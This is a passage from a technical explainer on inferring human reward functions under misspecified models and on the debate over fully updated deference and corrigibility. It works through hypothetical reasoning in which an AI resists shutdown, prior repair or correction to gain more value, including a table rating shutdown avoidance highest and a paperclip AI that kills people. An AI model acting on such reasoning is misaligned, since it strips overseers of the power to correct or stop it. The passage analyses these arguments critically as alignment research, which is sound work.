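If only one trip in a hundred gives Robbie any information about noise, learning is slow, but enough trips will still correct the prior. But when two explanations of Harriet's behaviour predict the same choices in every situation, no number of trips will help Robbie tell which is right.

Suppose she books the hotel on the lively square four times in five. One explanation is that she likes lively places and usually chooses well. Another is that she is a light sleeper who keeps underestimating the noise because she can't hear it in photographs. Both explanations give her bookings the same probability, so no booking changes the odds between them. If Robbie starts at nine to one in favour of the first explanation, it will still be there after a thousand trips. With the values used earlier, 20 for someone who likes lively places and −60 for a light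 sleeper, it will keep booking the hotel on the square.

Statisticians call an unknown quantity identifiable if different values of it always produce different patterns of data. Harriet's reward function is not identifiable here. If she is a light sleeper, Robbie's error is permanent, even though the prior gives the truth a weight of 10 per cent. In the last section, hotel choices could overcome a prior weight of one in a million. The convergence theorem of Bengio and colleagues does not cover cases where the reward function is not identifiable.

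### Any reward function can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by her reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes, so it serves as the human model. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing more to learn by watching her.

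They prove in Theorem 1 that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. They then give three pairs of planner and reward function that fit any person's behaviour perfectly.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
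|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Every habit and slip is exactly what she wants |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She always does the thing she least wants |
| Indifferent: ignores the reward function | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |

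If the robot believed the rational pair, it would help Harriet keep booking the square. If it believed the anti-rational pair, it would try to stop her, and if it believed the indifferent pair, it would have no reason to do anything.

The possible loss is large. For any reward function R, let M be the gap between the best and the worst that the agent could do under R. A plan that falls short of the best by d under R falls short by M − d under −R, so one of these shortfalls is at least M/2. Both R and −R fit the human's behaviour, so the agent's observations do not rule out either one.

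Opposite reward functions can also be natural explanations of the same behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

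### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. A prior can favour simplicity too, by halving a pair's weight for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails to pick out the reasonable pair, the one that matches human judgements about what is a mistake.

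If a planner and reward function fit the behaviour, a program can generate that behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A few lines of code can build each of the three pairs in the table from the behaviour, so all three are close to the simplest possible fit.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the reasonable pair is much more complicated, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The reasonable pair has to include the strength of this effect separately for chocolate and for wine. They call their argument for this step mostly qualitative and state its conclusion as a conjecture.

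One objection to this step is that the same reasoning would seem to rule out finding the laws of physics. A "law" that merely lists every event in history fits the data perfectly, but physicists can ignore it because the real laws are a far shorter way of producing the same events. Harriet's wants and failings, however complicated, might likewise be the shortest way of producing her behaviour. This objection weakens the conjecture, but it works only if human brains really divide into something like a reward function and a planner, and there isn't much reason to expect that. Physicists can also settle for good predictions, which any reward function and planner that together fit Harriet's behaviour would provide, whereas a robot needs the correct division because it acts on the reward function alone.

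A further result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If the sign of the reward function in any pair is reversed and the planner reverses it back, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows only slightly, so the reasonable pair and its opposite are about equally simple. If the reversal adds ten bits, the reasonable pair is about a thousand times as probable under the prior, and a robot that averages over the two will act sensibly. But those ten bits come from the programming language, not from anything Harriet did, and in another language the opposite pair could be shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that some contrived languages make the reasonable pair the simplest of all, so they limit their claims to languages that can express operations like this reversal briefly.

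### Assumptions that watching cannot supply

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that go beyond simplicity. An example would be that someone who misses a deadline probably didn't want to miss it. A designer has to build such assumptions into the prior, because no observation implies them. Asking Harriet what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, since her answers are behaviour too, and Robbie needs some assumption about how they relate to what she wants.

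Ruling out the bad pairs one at a time doesn't work well. A designer might require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated, which excludes all three pairs in the table. But a pair that uses the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the rational planner in the rest could still meet this requirement.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data with as few assumptions as possible. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out a person who always pursues the opposite of her reward function, so they also assumed either that she is close to optimal or that the robot already knows what she wants in some tasks. For example, if Robbie knows that Harriet needs to sleep before a speech, and she books the square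 the night before one, Robbie can infer that she underestimates noise.

Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated people who moved around a grid with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, while a neural network learned how they planned. Learning the planner led to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned imprecisely, which worsened the inferences far more than the learning improved them. An exact calculation with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better than the network.

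A bias that the robot knows about can even help it learn what a person values. In an example from Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so the robot can't tell from her path which one is. An optimistic person risks the hole and heads for the larger reward. Most work on learning people's biases has assumed that the way they choose stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead studies a person who is still learning.

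### Intervening instead of watching

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a more specific result about a person who learns from distorted experience. Suppose Harriet alternates between two restaurants while she finds out which is better. Her evenings are good 90 per cent of the time at one and 50 per cent at the other, but she registers only half of her good evenings as good. She then behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose evenings are good 45 and 25 per cent of the time. If Robbie sees only where she goes, its odds between these two explanations never change. In simulations of this kind of bias, classifiers that saw up to 800 choices per person distinguished biased from unbiased people no better than chance.

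The robot can sometimes tell a biased person from an unbiased one by interfering. Suppose Harriet has confirmation bias, so she remembers a bad evening as a good one if she already trusts the restaurant. Robbie could secretly spoil several evenings there in a row. An unbiased person would stop going, while Harriet would keep returning. In the simulations, about 16 consecutive spoiled evenings separated the two types almost completely.

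The test fails for the Harriet who misses half of her good evenings. She registers bad evenings correctly, just as an unbiased person does, so spoiling her evenings cannot distinguish her from one. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 forced failures would be far too disruptive in practice and that nobody should fabricate outcomes for real users. They leave open whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias.

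### How far a human model can be from the truth

A designer will usually have a human model that is roughly right. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how wrong it can be before the robot infers the wrong reward function. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the inference of a reward function from behaviour.)

The assumed human model, f, is a rule that gives the behaviour of a person with any given reward function, and g is the rule that real people follow. If the true reward function is R*, the robot observes g(R*) and settles on some reward function R′ for which its model predicts that behaviour, so f(R′) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if every R′ the robot could settle on is equivalent to R*. (They also require that f would succeed if it were correct, that it can account for any behaviour g produces, and that it differs from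 g.) Equivalence can be weak, meaning that the same policies (rules for acting in every situation) are best under both reward functions, or strong, meaning that both reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

A robot that uses the usual noisily rational model of people provably identifies the best policies exactly when real people, in every situation, choose the best actions more often than any others and choose every action at least occasionally. Suppose three hotels are worth 10, 6 and 0 to Harriet, but she books them 50, 20 and 30 per cent of the time because the worst one has attractive photographs. Robbie the robot correctly infers that the first hotel is best, but it also infers that the third is better than the second, so it books the third when the first is full.

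The robot can get the whole ranking right only if real people follow the noisily rational formula exactly, although it can be wrong about how noisy they are. A robot that assumes perfect rationality can't tolerate any error in its human model, even when judged by the weak standard.

In these results, even a tiny mistake in the ranking is a failure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore uses a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. By this measure, a human model is robust if the inferred reward function is always within a chosen distance of the true one.

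One of their theorems shows that if the robot is even slightly wrong about the rate at which people discount the future, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be any closer than a distance of 0.5 to the true one. It may therefore be no better than an unrelated reward function. This holds for every standard human model, in any environment where actions make a difference.

Suppose a party hotel gives Harriet a reward of 910 tonight and −1,000 tomorrow, and a quiet hotel gives her 5 tonight. On reflection, she thinks tomorrow should count for 0.91 as much as today. The party hotel is then worth 910 − 910 = 0, so the quiet one is better. When she books, though, she gives tomorrow a weight of only 0.90. The party hotel then seems to be worth 910 − 900 = 10, and she tends to choose it. If Robbie assumes that she books with a weight of 0.91, it concludes that the party hotel is better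 for her. The same reversal happens when the two weights differ by only 0.0001 if the party hotel's rewards are a hundred times larger.

They also prove that a very small change in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. Suppose two hotels differ in value by 0.02 and Harriet's noise parameter β is 1. She books the better one 50.5 per cent of the time, so a shift of one booking in a hundred makes the other look better. The mistake hardly matters to her if the hotels are nearly equal. But a very noisy person would choose the same way even if the hotels differed greatly, and an observer can't tell from Harriet's choices which case applies.

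These are worst-case results, and the discounting example needs enormous rewards that almost cancel. A prior that rules out such reward functions could restore the guarantee. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward function lies in a restricted set with probability 1 − δ, the robot chooses a reward function from that set, and the human model is robust on it, then the inference is good with at least that probability. The designer has to choose a set that includes the true reward function, and the robot can't tell from its observations whether the set does.

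### A wrong noise level

The only error that the noisily rational model tolerates well is a wrong value for β, the noise level. Milli and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that a robot acting on the maximum likelihood estimate behaves the same whatever β it assumes. Under this model, a person's choices depend on her weights θ only through θ/β, so doubling the assumed β doubles every estimated weight and leaves the best action unchanged.

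The theorem also shows that the best Bayesian robot lacks this protection, because β determines how strongly the evidence counts against the prior. Suppose Harriet's preferred hotel is worth 2 more to her than the other, and Robbie starts with odds of nine to one that she prefers the square. She orders the quiet hotel twice. If β is 1, each order multiplies the odds that she prefers quiet by e², about 7.4. The odds are then about six to one in favour of quiet, and Robbie obeys. If Robbie assumes that β is 4, each order multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. They are still about 3.3 to one against quiet, so Robbie books the square, and Harriet would have to give the order five times in total before Robbie obeyed. A maximum likelihood robot obeys the first order in both cases.

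Milli and colleagues take this as a reason to consider robots other than the theoretically optimal one. But the protection covers only the amount of noise in human choices, not a systematic mistake such as underestimating street noise. Using a single best estimate also discards the uncertainty that gives a robot a reason to ask, as in the simulations by Benavoli and colleagues.

### A wrong list of options

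A robot can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger pack. Her purchase is no evidence about her tastes, because she saw only one pack. A robot that thinks she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

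They tested such errors on four simulated grids containing lava and a goal worth 2. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to her, and the robot used Bayes' rule to infer her reward function. The robot's prior included the true reward function, but its list of the routes she could have shown was wrong. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that had the right list, and it is negative if the wrong list helped.

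| Robot's list of her options | Is the best option on either list open to her? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some added | No | 2.059 |

The first two rows cancel. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same option from either list and, for any two lists, the robot is as likely to have the first and the person the second as the reverse. Under these conditions, swapping their lists turns every loss into an equal gain. Individual robots still lose or gain, and in the experiments the lists that were too short tended to make them overconfident.

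In the last row, the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. For example, she may have only two routes, both bad, and pick the one with slightly less lava. If the robot thinks she turned down several shorter routes with less lava, it infers that she likes lava and long walks, when in fact she dislikes both. Such cases are uncommon but severe. The median regret was zero, and one of the 24 cases accounted for about half of the total regret.

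Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list, which makes the worst kind of error less likely. Their test of a realistic bias shows the limits of this advice. They simulated a person who assumes a route must end at the goal and therefore never considers a route that avoids the lava by stopping elsewhere. The robot's list included that route, so the robot inferred that she had rejected it. The regret was 0.666, a third of the value of the goal.

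## The problem of fully updated deference

A robot that expects to learn nothing more from Harriet has no reason to heed her objections. It acts on the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, however wrong they are. Critics of reward-uncertain agents argue that the problem starts earlier, because a capable agent can foresee reaching this point and has reason to protect itself until then.

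The standard version of the argument is *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from about 2017 on Arbital, a website of technical explanations. It gives the case of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, against the approach of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's group at Berkeley.

### Why the agent might accept shutdown

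In the article's example, an AI assigns a probability of 1/3 to each of three reward functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃. No single outcome is close to the best under all three. The AI also believes that people act on whichever function is correct, so if U₂ is correct, for instance, people left to themselves will bring about something fairly good under U₂.

The AI comes to favour U₁ and starts acting on it, and its programmers reach for the off switch. The AI takes this as evidence that U₁ is wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ with a probability of 1/2 each. Let c be the outcome it would bring about by maximising the average of these two, and let v₂ and v₃ be the outcomes that people would bring about if U₂ or U₃ were correct. The AI prefers shutdown to the compromise c whenever

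½ U₂(c) + ½ U₃(c) < ½ U₂(v₂) + ½ U₃(v₃).

The same outcome c appears twice on the left because the AI doesn't know which function is correct. On the right, the outcome changes with the correct function because people know which one it is. People can therefore do better than the AI even if they are much less capable.

Suppose the two functions are equally likely, and the best outcome the AI could reach for each scores 100 under that function and 0 under the other. Picking one of these outcomes is then worth 50 on average, as is a half-and-half compromise. If people would reach 60 on their own, the AI prefers to shut down. With a hundred equally likely candidates left, the AI's best guess would be worth only 1, so it would prefer to shut down if people would score anything above 1 on their own.

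Deference can fail even here if the AI considers only a few candidate reward functions and people's actions score poorly on all of them. An AI that thinks people want either a universe of paperclips or a universe of staples would fill half the universe with each instead of deferring, because nothing people are likely to do would score as well.

### One more option

The AI could also avoid shutdown, gather all the evidence it can, and then act on its updated beliefs. Suppose it would end up with the correct reward function nine times in ten.

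| What the AI does | Value by its own estimate |
|---|---|
| Carries on with U₁ | 0 |
| Switches to U₂ or to U₃ | 50 |
| Aims for a compromise between them | 50 |
| Lets people switch it off | 60 |
| Avoids shutdown, learns, then acts | 90 |

Shutdown is now the second-best option. It would be the best again if the AI thought it had less than a 60 per cent chance of finding the correct function. Adding more candidate functions doesn't change this, so long as the AI can use evidence to distinguish them.

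Good's theorem about free information explained why a robot should want to hear Harriet's answer. Here it gives the AI a reason to avoid the off switch, because an AI that stays on can observe first and choose afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that a second source of evidence could have this effect. The Arbital argument implies that a capable agent will nearly always have such a source, because it can watch what people do.

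The argument applies to capable agents. If the AI were so weak that the best outcome it could achieve scored 55, it would accept shutdown however much it expected to learn. If a weak AI lets people switch it off, that is therefore poor evidence that a stronger AI with the same design would too.

If the AI's beliefs are accurate, nothing in the table is bad for people. They get 90 on average from an AI that refuses to shut down and 60 without it.

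### The step that depends on the prior

Once the AI has all the evidence it can reasonably get, it will act on a single, fixed reward function, T, because it averages over any remaining uncertainty. The prior and the human model determine which T the AI reaches from given evidence. If the best outcome under T is bad for people, the AI has the same reasons to resist them as it would if a programmer had typed in T at the start.

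In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Scott Alexander illustrates this with an AI that thinks people want a universe full of blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and people rush to switch it off. They argue that it should let them, because people left in charge would at least fill the universe with the right colour. The AI asks what their favourite colour is. They answer red, so it kills them all and makes red paperclips. It has learned something true about human preferences, but this doesn't help anyone, because every goal it considers possible is about office supplies.

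The AI also has a reason to resist shutdown before it asks about the colour, because shutdown would prevent it from ever acting on what it was going to learn. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that predicts what it will end up learning and then ignores the "frantically waving humans" who report a mistake in the learning process.

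Robbie also resists repairs to its prior in the same way. Suppose a designer notices that none of Robbie's candidate reward functions takes noise into account and wants to add some that do. Robbie expects the new prior to lead it to a different target, which scores worse under its current candidates, so it has a reason to prevent the change, much as Carey's faulty robot has a reason to avoid its shutdown button.

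According to Arbital, an AI with the wrong target may still cause no conflict if its best achievable outcome is also best for people, if its goal is a limited task, or if it would lose more by resisting people than it could gain. In the example, if people could reach 89 by themselves and the AI would lose 2 by resisting them, it would let them switch it off.

The weakest premise is that T will be far from human values for any prior anyone now knows how to write. The article supports it mainly by reporting that critics had quickly found faults in every formal proposal up to 2017. That record is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how bad the best outcome under T would be. The earlier results on missing features and unidentifiable rewards give better reasons to expect errors, though some of them would be harmless.

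### Putting the true reward function on the list

In Arbital's example, the human reward function V is not one of the three candidates. Defenders of reward uncertainty reply that everyone already agrees a prior must not give the truth zero probability. If V is one of the candidates, they say, an AI that refuses shutdown because it thinks shutdown would be worse for people does them good if it is right. Otherwise it has made an ordinary factual mistake, which more capable systems should make less often. On this view, the problem of fully updated deference is a combination of two others, a wrong prior and the difficulty of keeping a powerful system's beliefs accurate.

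But the paperclip AI makes no factual mistake that more intelligence would correct. It correctly predicts what people will do and what will happen to them, and its prior determines whether it counts those outcomes as good. Including V in the prior isn't always enough either, because human behaviour may fit V and a harmful alternative equally well.

The two sides also use the example for different purposes. Defenders set prior error aside to see whether any other problem remains. The critics mostly expect the prior to be wrong or the evidence to be insufficient, and they want an off switch that works anyway. For them, setting prior error aside would exclude the case the switch is meant to handle.

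The defenders seem right that the argument adds no new source of error. With a good enough prior, the agent learns a good target. But the argument shows that uncertainty about the reward function does not protect against a bad prior, though the off-switch theorem can easily give the impression that it does.

### Aligned and corrigible

Here, an agent is aligned if the goals it ends up pursuing are good for people, and corrigible if it accepts correction even when its design contains errors. Alexander calls an AI that is good enough never to need stopping a "sovereign". Such an AI might refuse a mistaken order to shut down, so it can be aligned without being corrigible. An AI with terrible goals that does not interfere with its off switch is corrigible without being aligned.

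Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, make a similar separation formally. They define shutdown instructability, a variant of corrigibility, and analyse shutdown alignment as a related but distinct concept. They prove that a shutdown instructable agent shuts down when appropriate, preserves human autonomy and avoids harming the user.

Defenders of reward uncertainty are mostly concerned with alignment. They can accept that a capable agent with a good prior would prevent people from shutting it down, because by assumption people would be better off if it did. MIRI argues that AIs need to be corrigible. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints some of MIRI's arguments, describes the aim as building AIs that help their programmers "even though they aren't yet perfectly aligned".

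People can't tell from the refusal alone whether the AI is aligned and knows better or is misaligned and doesn't, because either AI would calculate that staying on is worth 90. People who trust the prior have reason to accept the refusal, but they would need evidence for that trust apart from the AI's own estimate.

Some researchers doubt that anyone should ask for unlimited corrigibility. A commenter on Jeremy Gillen's essay *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) argues that a rational agent can't let people keep changing their minds forever without eventually concluding that they are confused. Gillen answers that an agent which "stops being corrigible after some number of updates" was never corrigible in the intended sense. The commenter may be right that a good learner would eventually have to stop listening. But that is an objection to getting corrigibility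 from uncertainty, and a designer could still build it in some other way.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* does this by making deference a separate objective ranked above the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a method meant to work for any goal. It objects that the off-switch result applies only to an AI already trying to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to ensure.

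### Russell's reply

Alexander published a short debate between Russell and Yudkowsky about this. Russell wrote that the MIRI argument "simply seems to misunderstand the CHAI proposal". An assistance-game agent starts from a weak prior and narrows it gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission while it still has something to learn. It could become certain of a very bad reward function only if its designer had given every other function a probability of zero.

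Yudkowsky replied that the agent doesn't need to be certain. It stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, then maximises the average of the remaining candidate reward functions. Yudkowsky expects that average to be far from human values under any rule people can now state, and expects an AI that maximises it to destroy everything people value.

Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed less about whether learning values is progress. Russell objected to the charge that CHAI had merely moved the problem up a level, arguing that writing a correct square-root algorithm achieves more than guessing one square root. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he said that even a perfect rule would produce an aligned sovereign rather than a corrigible AI, and that if the code were missing a line,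 the AI wouldn't let anyone add it.

Russell also considered a prior that omits the true reward function but includes one that is 0.1 per cent different, meaning that people would get at least 99.9 per cent of the available value. People would probably still do far better than they would on their own. Alexander had pointed out that an AI with a target 0.1 per cent off would also resist shutdown. These points are compatible because an AI can resist shutdown even when the difference hardly matters to people.

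But Russell's example assumes that the error is small where the AI ends up. A prior can be right about most outcomes and still lead to a T that ranks a disaster highest, as with the agent at the railway junction.

Alexander didn't side with either Russell or Yudkowsky, but suggested that their dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a model of what people want that is wrong and can't be corrected. If it couldn't, Russell's position makes sense, and if it could, Yudkowsky's does. This seems the right way to judge whether the AI is safe, but it doesn't determine whether the AI is corrigible, since even an AI with the right model may refuse to shut down.

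### Can the agent foresee its own update?

According to the argument for early resistance, an agent that can predict what it will come to believe behaves as if it already believed it. Gillen's commenter objects that a Bayesian agent can't predict which way its beliefs will move. If it expected the evidence to raise its probability for U₂ from 50 to 60 per cent on average, it should already assign U₂ 60 per cent.

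This is correct, but the agent doesn't need to know which candidate it will settle on. In the example, it is evenly split between U₂ and U₃ and still knows that learning first is worth 90. It can also predict anything that all its candidates have in common. The paperclip AI knows that its goal will involve office supplies, even though it can't predict the colour.

Some commenters on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* raise a different objection, that neither people nor language models behave like ideal maximisers of expected utility. If they are right, the argument applies less well to real agents, but so does the off-switch theorem, which assumes the same kind of agent.

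### Do people know something the agent can't learn?

If the agent could never find out what people know, it could benefit from their knowledge only by leaving them in charge. A designer might therefore try to make it believe that no observation can reveal whether U₂ or U₃ is correct.

Arbital argues that this defeats itself. The agent defers only if it thinks people would do different things under U₂ and U₃, and it can watch for those differences. If people would instead do the same thing in either case, and that was fairly good under both, a more capable agent could probably find something better under both. If human behaviour has nothing to do with the correct function, the agent has no reason to defer to people.

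The dilemma is less severe when the evidence takes a long time to appear. People's current behavior may not reveal what they would want after fifty years of reflection. An agent that needed this evidence would have to leave them free for fifty years, which is much of what the designers wanted. But it would still prefer that nobody be able to switch it off while it watched.

### Does the agent have to stay on?

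Russell treats "do nothing, keep observing" as another action the robot can propose. If this action is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem. If it might do harm, for instance because the robot is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the off-switch theorem applies and the robot should let people decide.

This works if the robot thinks that staying on could be bad for people. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* makes a related point by comparing the agent to a dog that may want to eat something disgusting but still prefer to drop it once its owner asks. A shutdown request is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, and it may also matter in itself to an agent that cares about respecting human preferences. On this account, expecting the agent to resist requires assuming that it is badly confused about human preferences or cares little about them.

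Suppose the AI in the table also sees a 1 per cent chance that it will do terrible damage, with a value of −900, if it stays on to learn. Staying on is then worth 0.99 × 90 − 0.01 × 900, or about 80, which is still more than 60. Now people ask it to shut down. The AI expects such a request 99 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 20 per cent of the time if it is not. The request therefore raises its probability of danger to about 4.8 per cent and lowers the value of staying on to about 43. This is less than 60, so the AI shuts down.

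As in Carey's game, the request works only because the prior gives the danger some weight. Even then, one request may no longer be enough if the AI gathers sufficient evidence that it is harmless, as judged by its own candidate reward functions.

Arbital therefore looks for a doubt that learning would not remove, and compares it to a puzzle called Death in Damascus. A person must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told her that whichever city she chooses will be the wrong one. An agent with a similar belief would expect any conclusion it reached about its reward function to be wrong, even after correcting for that expectation, and would decide that its best choice was to shut down. An ordinary Bayesian agent doesn't reason this way, because it corrects for any evidence of a mistake and then trusts the corrected answer. Gillen notes that a toy prior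 that never updates certain abstract beliefs is easy to construct, but thinks putting one into a realistic general-purpose reasoner would be an impressive achievement.

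## Broader priors and tests for a missing hypothesis

An agent that permanently doubts its own conclusions is still only a toy construction, so most designers have tried two simpler repairs. They add more reward functions to the prior, or give the agent a way to detect that none of its candidates fits.

### What extra uncertainty costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants increases its incentive to wait but lowers the value it produces. The value falls because the robot must choose what to propose before anyone can approve it. Suppose Robbie can propose one of two hotels, and Harriet reliably refuses a bad one. The first is worth 6 to everybody. The second is worth 0 to the average customer, with a standard deviation of 10, and Robbie has a hint that it is worth 16 to Harriet. If the hint's error also has a standard deviation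 of 10, the best estimate is 8, and proposing the second hotel is worth about 8.5, counting Harriet's right to refuse. If Robbie instead believes the error's standard deviation is 30, it lowers its estimate to 1.6 and values the proposal at about 4.6. Its incentive to ask before booking the second hotel rises from about 0.5 to 3, but it now proposes the first hotel, and Harriet gets 6 instead of an expected 8.5.

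More actions make this worse because the hints then matter more. If Robbie has accurate beliefs about the hints and picks the most promising of two hotels like the second one, the average value is about 4. With ten such hotels, it is about 11. A robot that ignored the hints would get 0 in both cases.

These losses are relative to a designer who knows the true distribution. A designer who doesn't know it will build in either too much uncertainty or too little, and too much usually does less harm, as in the earlier hotel example. But a broader prior over the same features doesn't make up for a missing one, such as Harriet's dislike of noise.

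### Longer lists

The designer has to add candidates to repair the omission. Suppose there are 30 features that Harriet might or might not care about. A uniform prior over the billion or so possible combinations gives each one less than a billionth of the weight. At 0.1 nats of evidence per trip, the right combination would need about 208 trips to reach the same weight as a candidate that started with nearly all of it.

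The small weight on each candidate need not be a problem, because many candidates together can still have a large total weight. Half of the billion combinations include noise, so Robbie starts with a probability of 1/2 that noise matters. Whether Robbie buys Harriet the flat above the nightclub depends on the total weight of all the candidates under which the flat is a disaster. A designer who adds candidates should check such totals.

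Computation is a harder problem. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, gave a robot three features and allowed each a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1. Ignoring overall scale, this left 19 distinct combinations. The same grid has 59,049 points for ten features and about 3.5 billion for twenty, before removing duplicates. Carey argues that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable, so designers will need many approximations, each of which could introduce a bug.

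### A prior over every computable reward function

The broadest option is to include every reward function that a computer program can calculate. A universal prior does this and, like the simplicity prior in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, halves a function's weight for each extra bit of program length. It gives the human's reward function positive weight if that function is computable.

That weight may be far too small to help. At 0.1 nats per trip, Robbie needs about seven more trips for each extra bit in the true function's program. If that program is 1,000 bits longer than a simpler rival's, he needs about 6,900 trips to reach even odds, which would take more than 570 years at one trip a month.

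The weights also depend on the programming language. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another by using a translator of fixed length, so changing the language changes each weight by at most a fixed factor. This makes no difference in the long run, but a translator of 100 bits allows a factor of about 10³⁰, equal to the evidence from nearly 700 trips. Leike and Hutter built their dogmatic priors, which keep an agent from ever exploring, by choosing a perverse language. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the language can also determine whether a reward function or its exact opposite counts as simpler, and observing behaviour cannot correct that choice.

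Nobody could run such an agent exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a function. And even if the prior includes every computable reward function, none of them can assign different rewards to two outcomes that the agent's model of the world treats as the same.

### Obeying during a trial period

Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features based on how a robot that acts on the maximum likelihood estimate responds to its first order. If some weights make that order the best action, the robot settles on such weights and obeys. This requires a cap on the size of the weights, because larger weights always fit a single order better. The robot therefore disobeys a first order only if the order is dominated, meaning that no weights make it the best action.

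The robot therefore begins with a trial period in which it obeys every order. For each one, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first it received. If the share it would have obeyed is close to one, it starts acting on its own estimate after the trial. If the share is lower, it probably has the wrong features, and it keeps obeying permanently. Harriet's order for the quiet middle hotel, which no weights on comfort and location could justify, would be evidence that Robbie's list of features is wrong.

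Milli and colleagues added a ten-order test to the simulations where missing features had made robots too disobedient. Robots with missing features did better with the test, and robots with a complete list of features did as well as before.

The test is best at finding large gaps. If the human cares about ten features and the robot's model includes only one, she will soon give an order the robot can't justify. But if the model includes nine of the ten, the robot can justify any of ten actions in general position, so it will pass with a perfect score.

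The test also doesn't work for the Bayesian agent in the off-switch theorem. An agent that acts on its posterior mean may disobey a justifiable first order because its prior favors a different action, so disobedience doesn't show that a feature is missing. Milli and colleagues say it is unclear what simple property could replace obedience to the first order for such an agent.

### When two actions look like one

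Carey gives a counterexample in which the robot passes the trial and then does unlimited damage. At each step, the human chooses between a better action and a worse one. The robot's model treats the two as a single action, and the robot always performs the worse version of it. During the trial, the robot sees the human order this action every time. Its predictions seem perfect, so it stops obeying and performs the worse action from then on.

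Suppose a hotel has courtyard rooms and street rooms, and Robbie's booking system lists both as "the Grand". Harriet orders a courtyard room on ten trips. Robbie records ten orders for the Grand and passes the test because it predicted all of them, but it then books her a street room on every later trip. If the better action were shutting down, a robot could likewise pass the test and permanently ignore its off switch.

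The error here is in the robot's list of actions, not its reward prior, and Milli and colleagues designed their test for missing features. But Carey's broader point is fair. A test that compares predictions with observations depends on the system that produces both, and here the same bug corrupts them in the same way. Carey concludes that a system that handles only some kinds of error will be incorrigible with respect to the others.

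### Corrections that a robot arm could not explain

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, built an early test of this kind for a real robot. A person who wants a robot arm to carry a cup farther from her body might push the arm away and accidentally lower it a little. If the robot can represent distance to the table but not distance to people, then under an ordinary learning rule it infers that she wants the cup lower.

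Their robot estimates how efficient the push was. If she had wanted only to lower the cup, she could have done so with a much smaller push straight down. The robot's confidence that it understands her is

confidence = k / (2 × (|u|² − |u*|²)),

where u is the push she gave, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k is the number of joints she can push on, which was seven for their arm. Suppose |u|² is 10 in some unit. If a push of 9.5 was the least that would do, the confidence is 7. If a push of 1 would have done, it is about 0.4.

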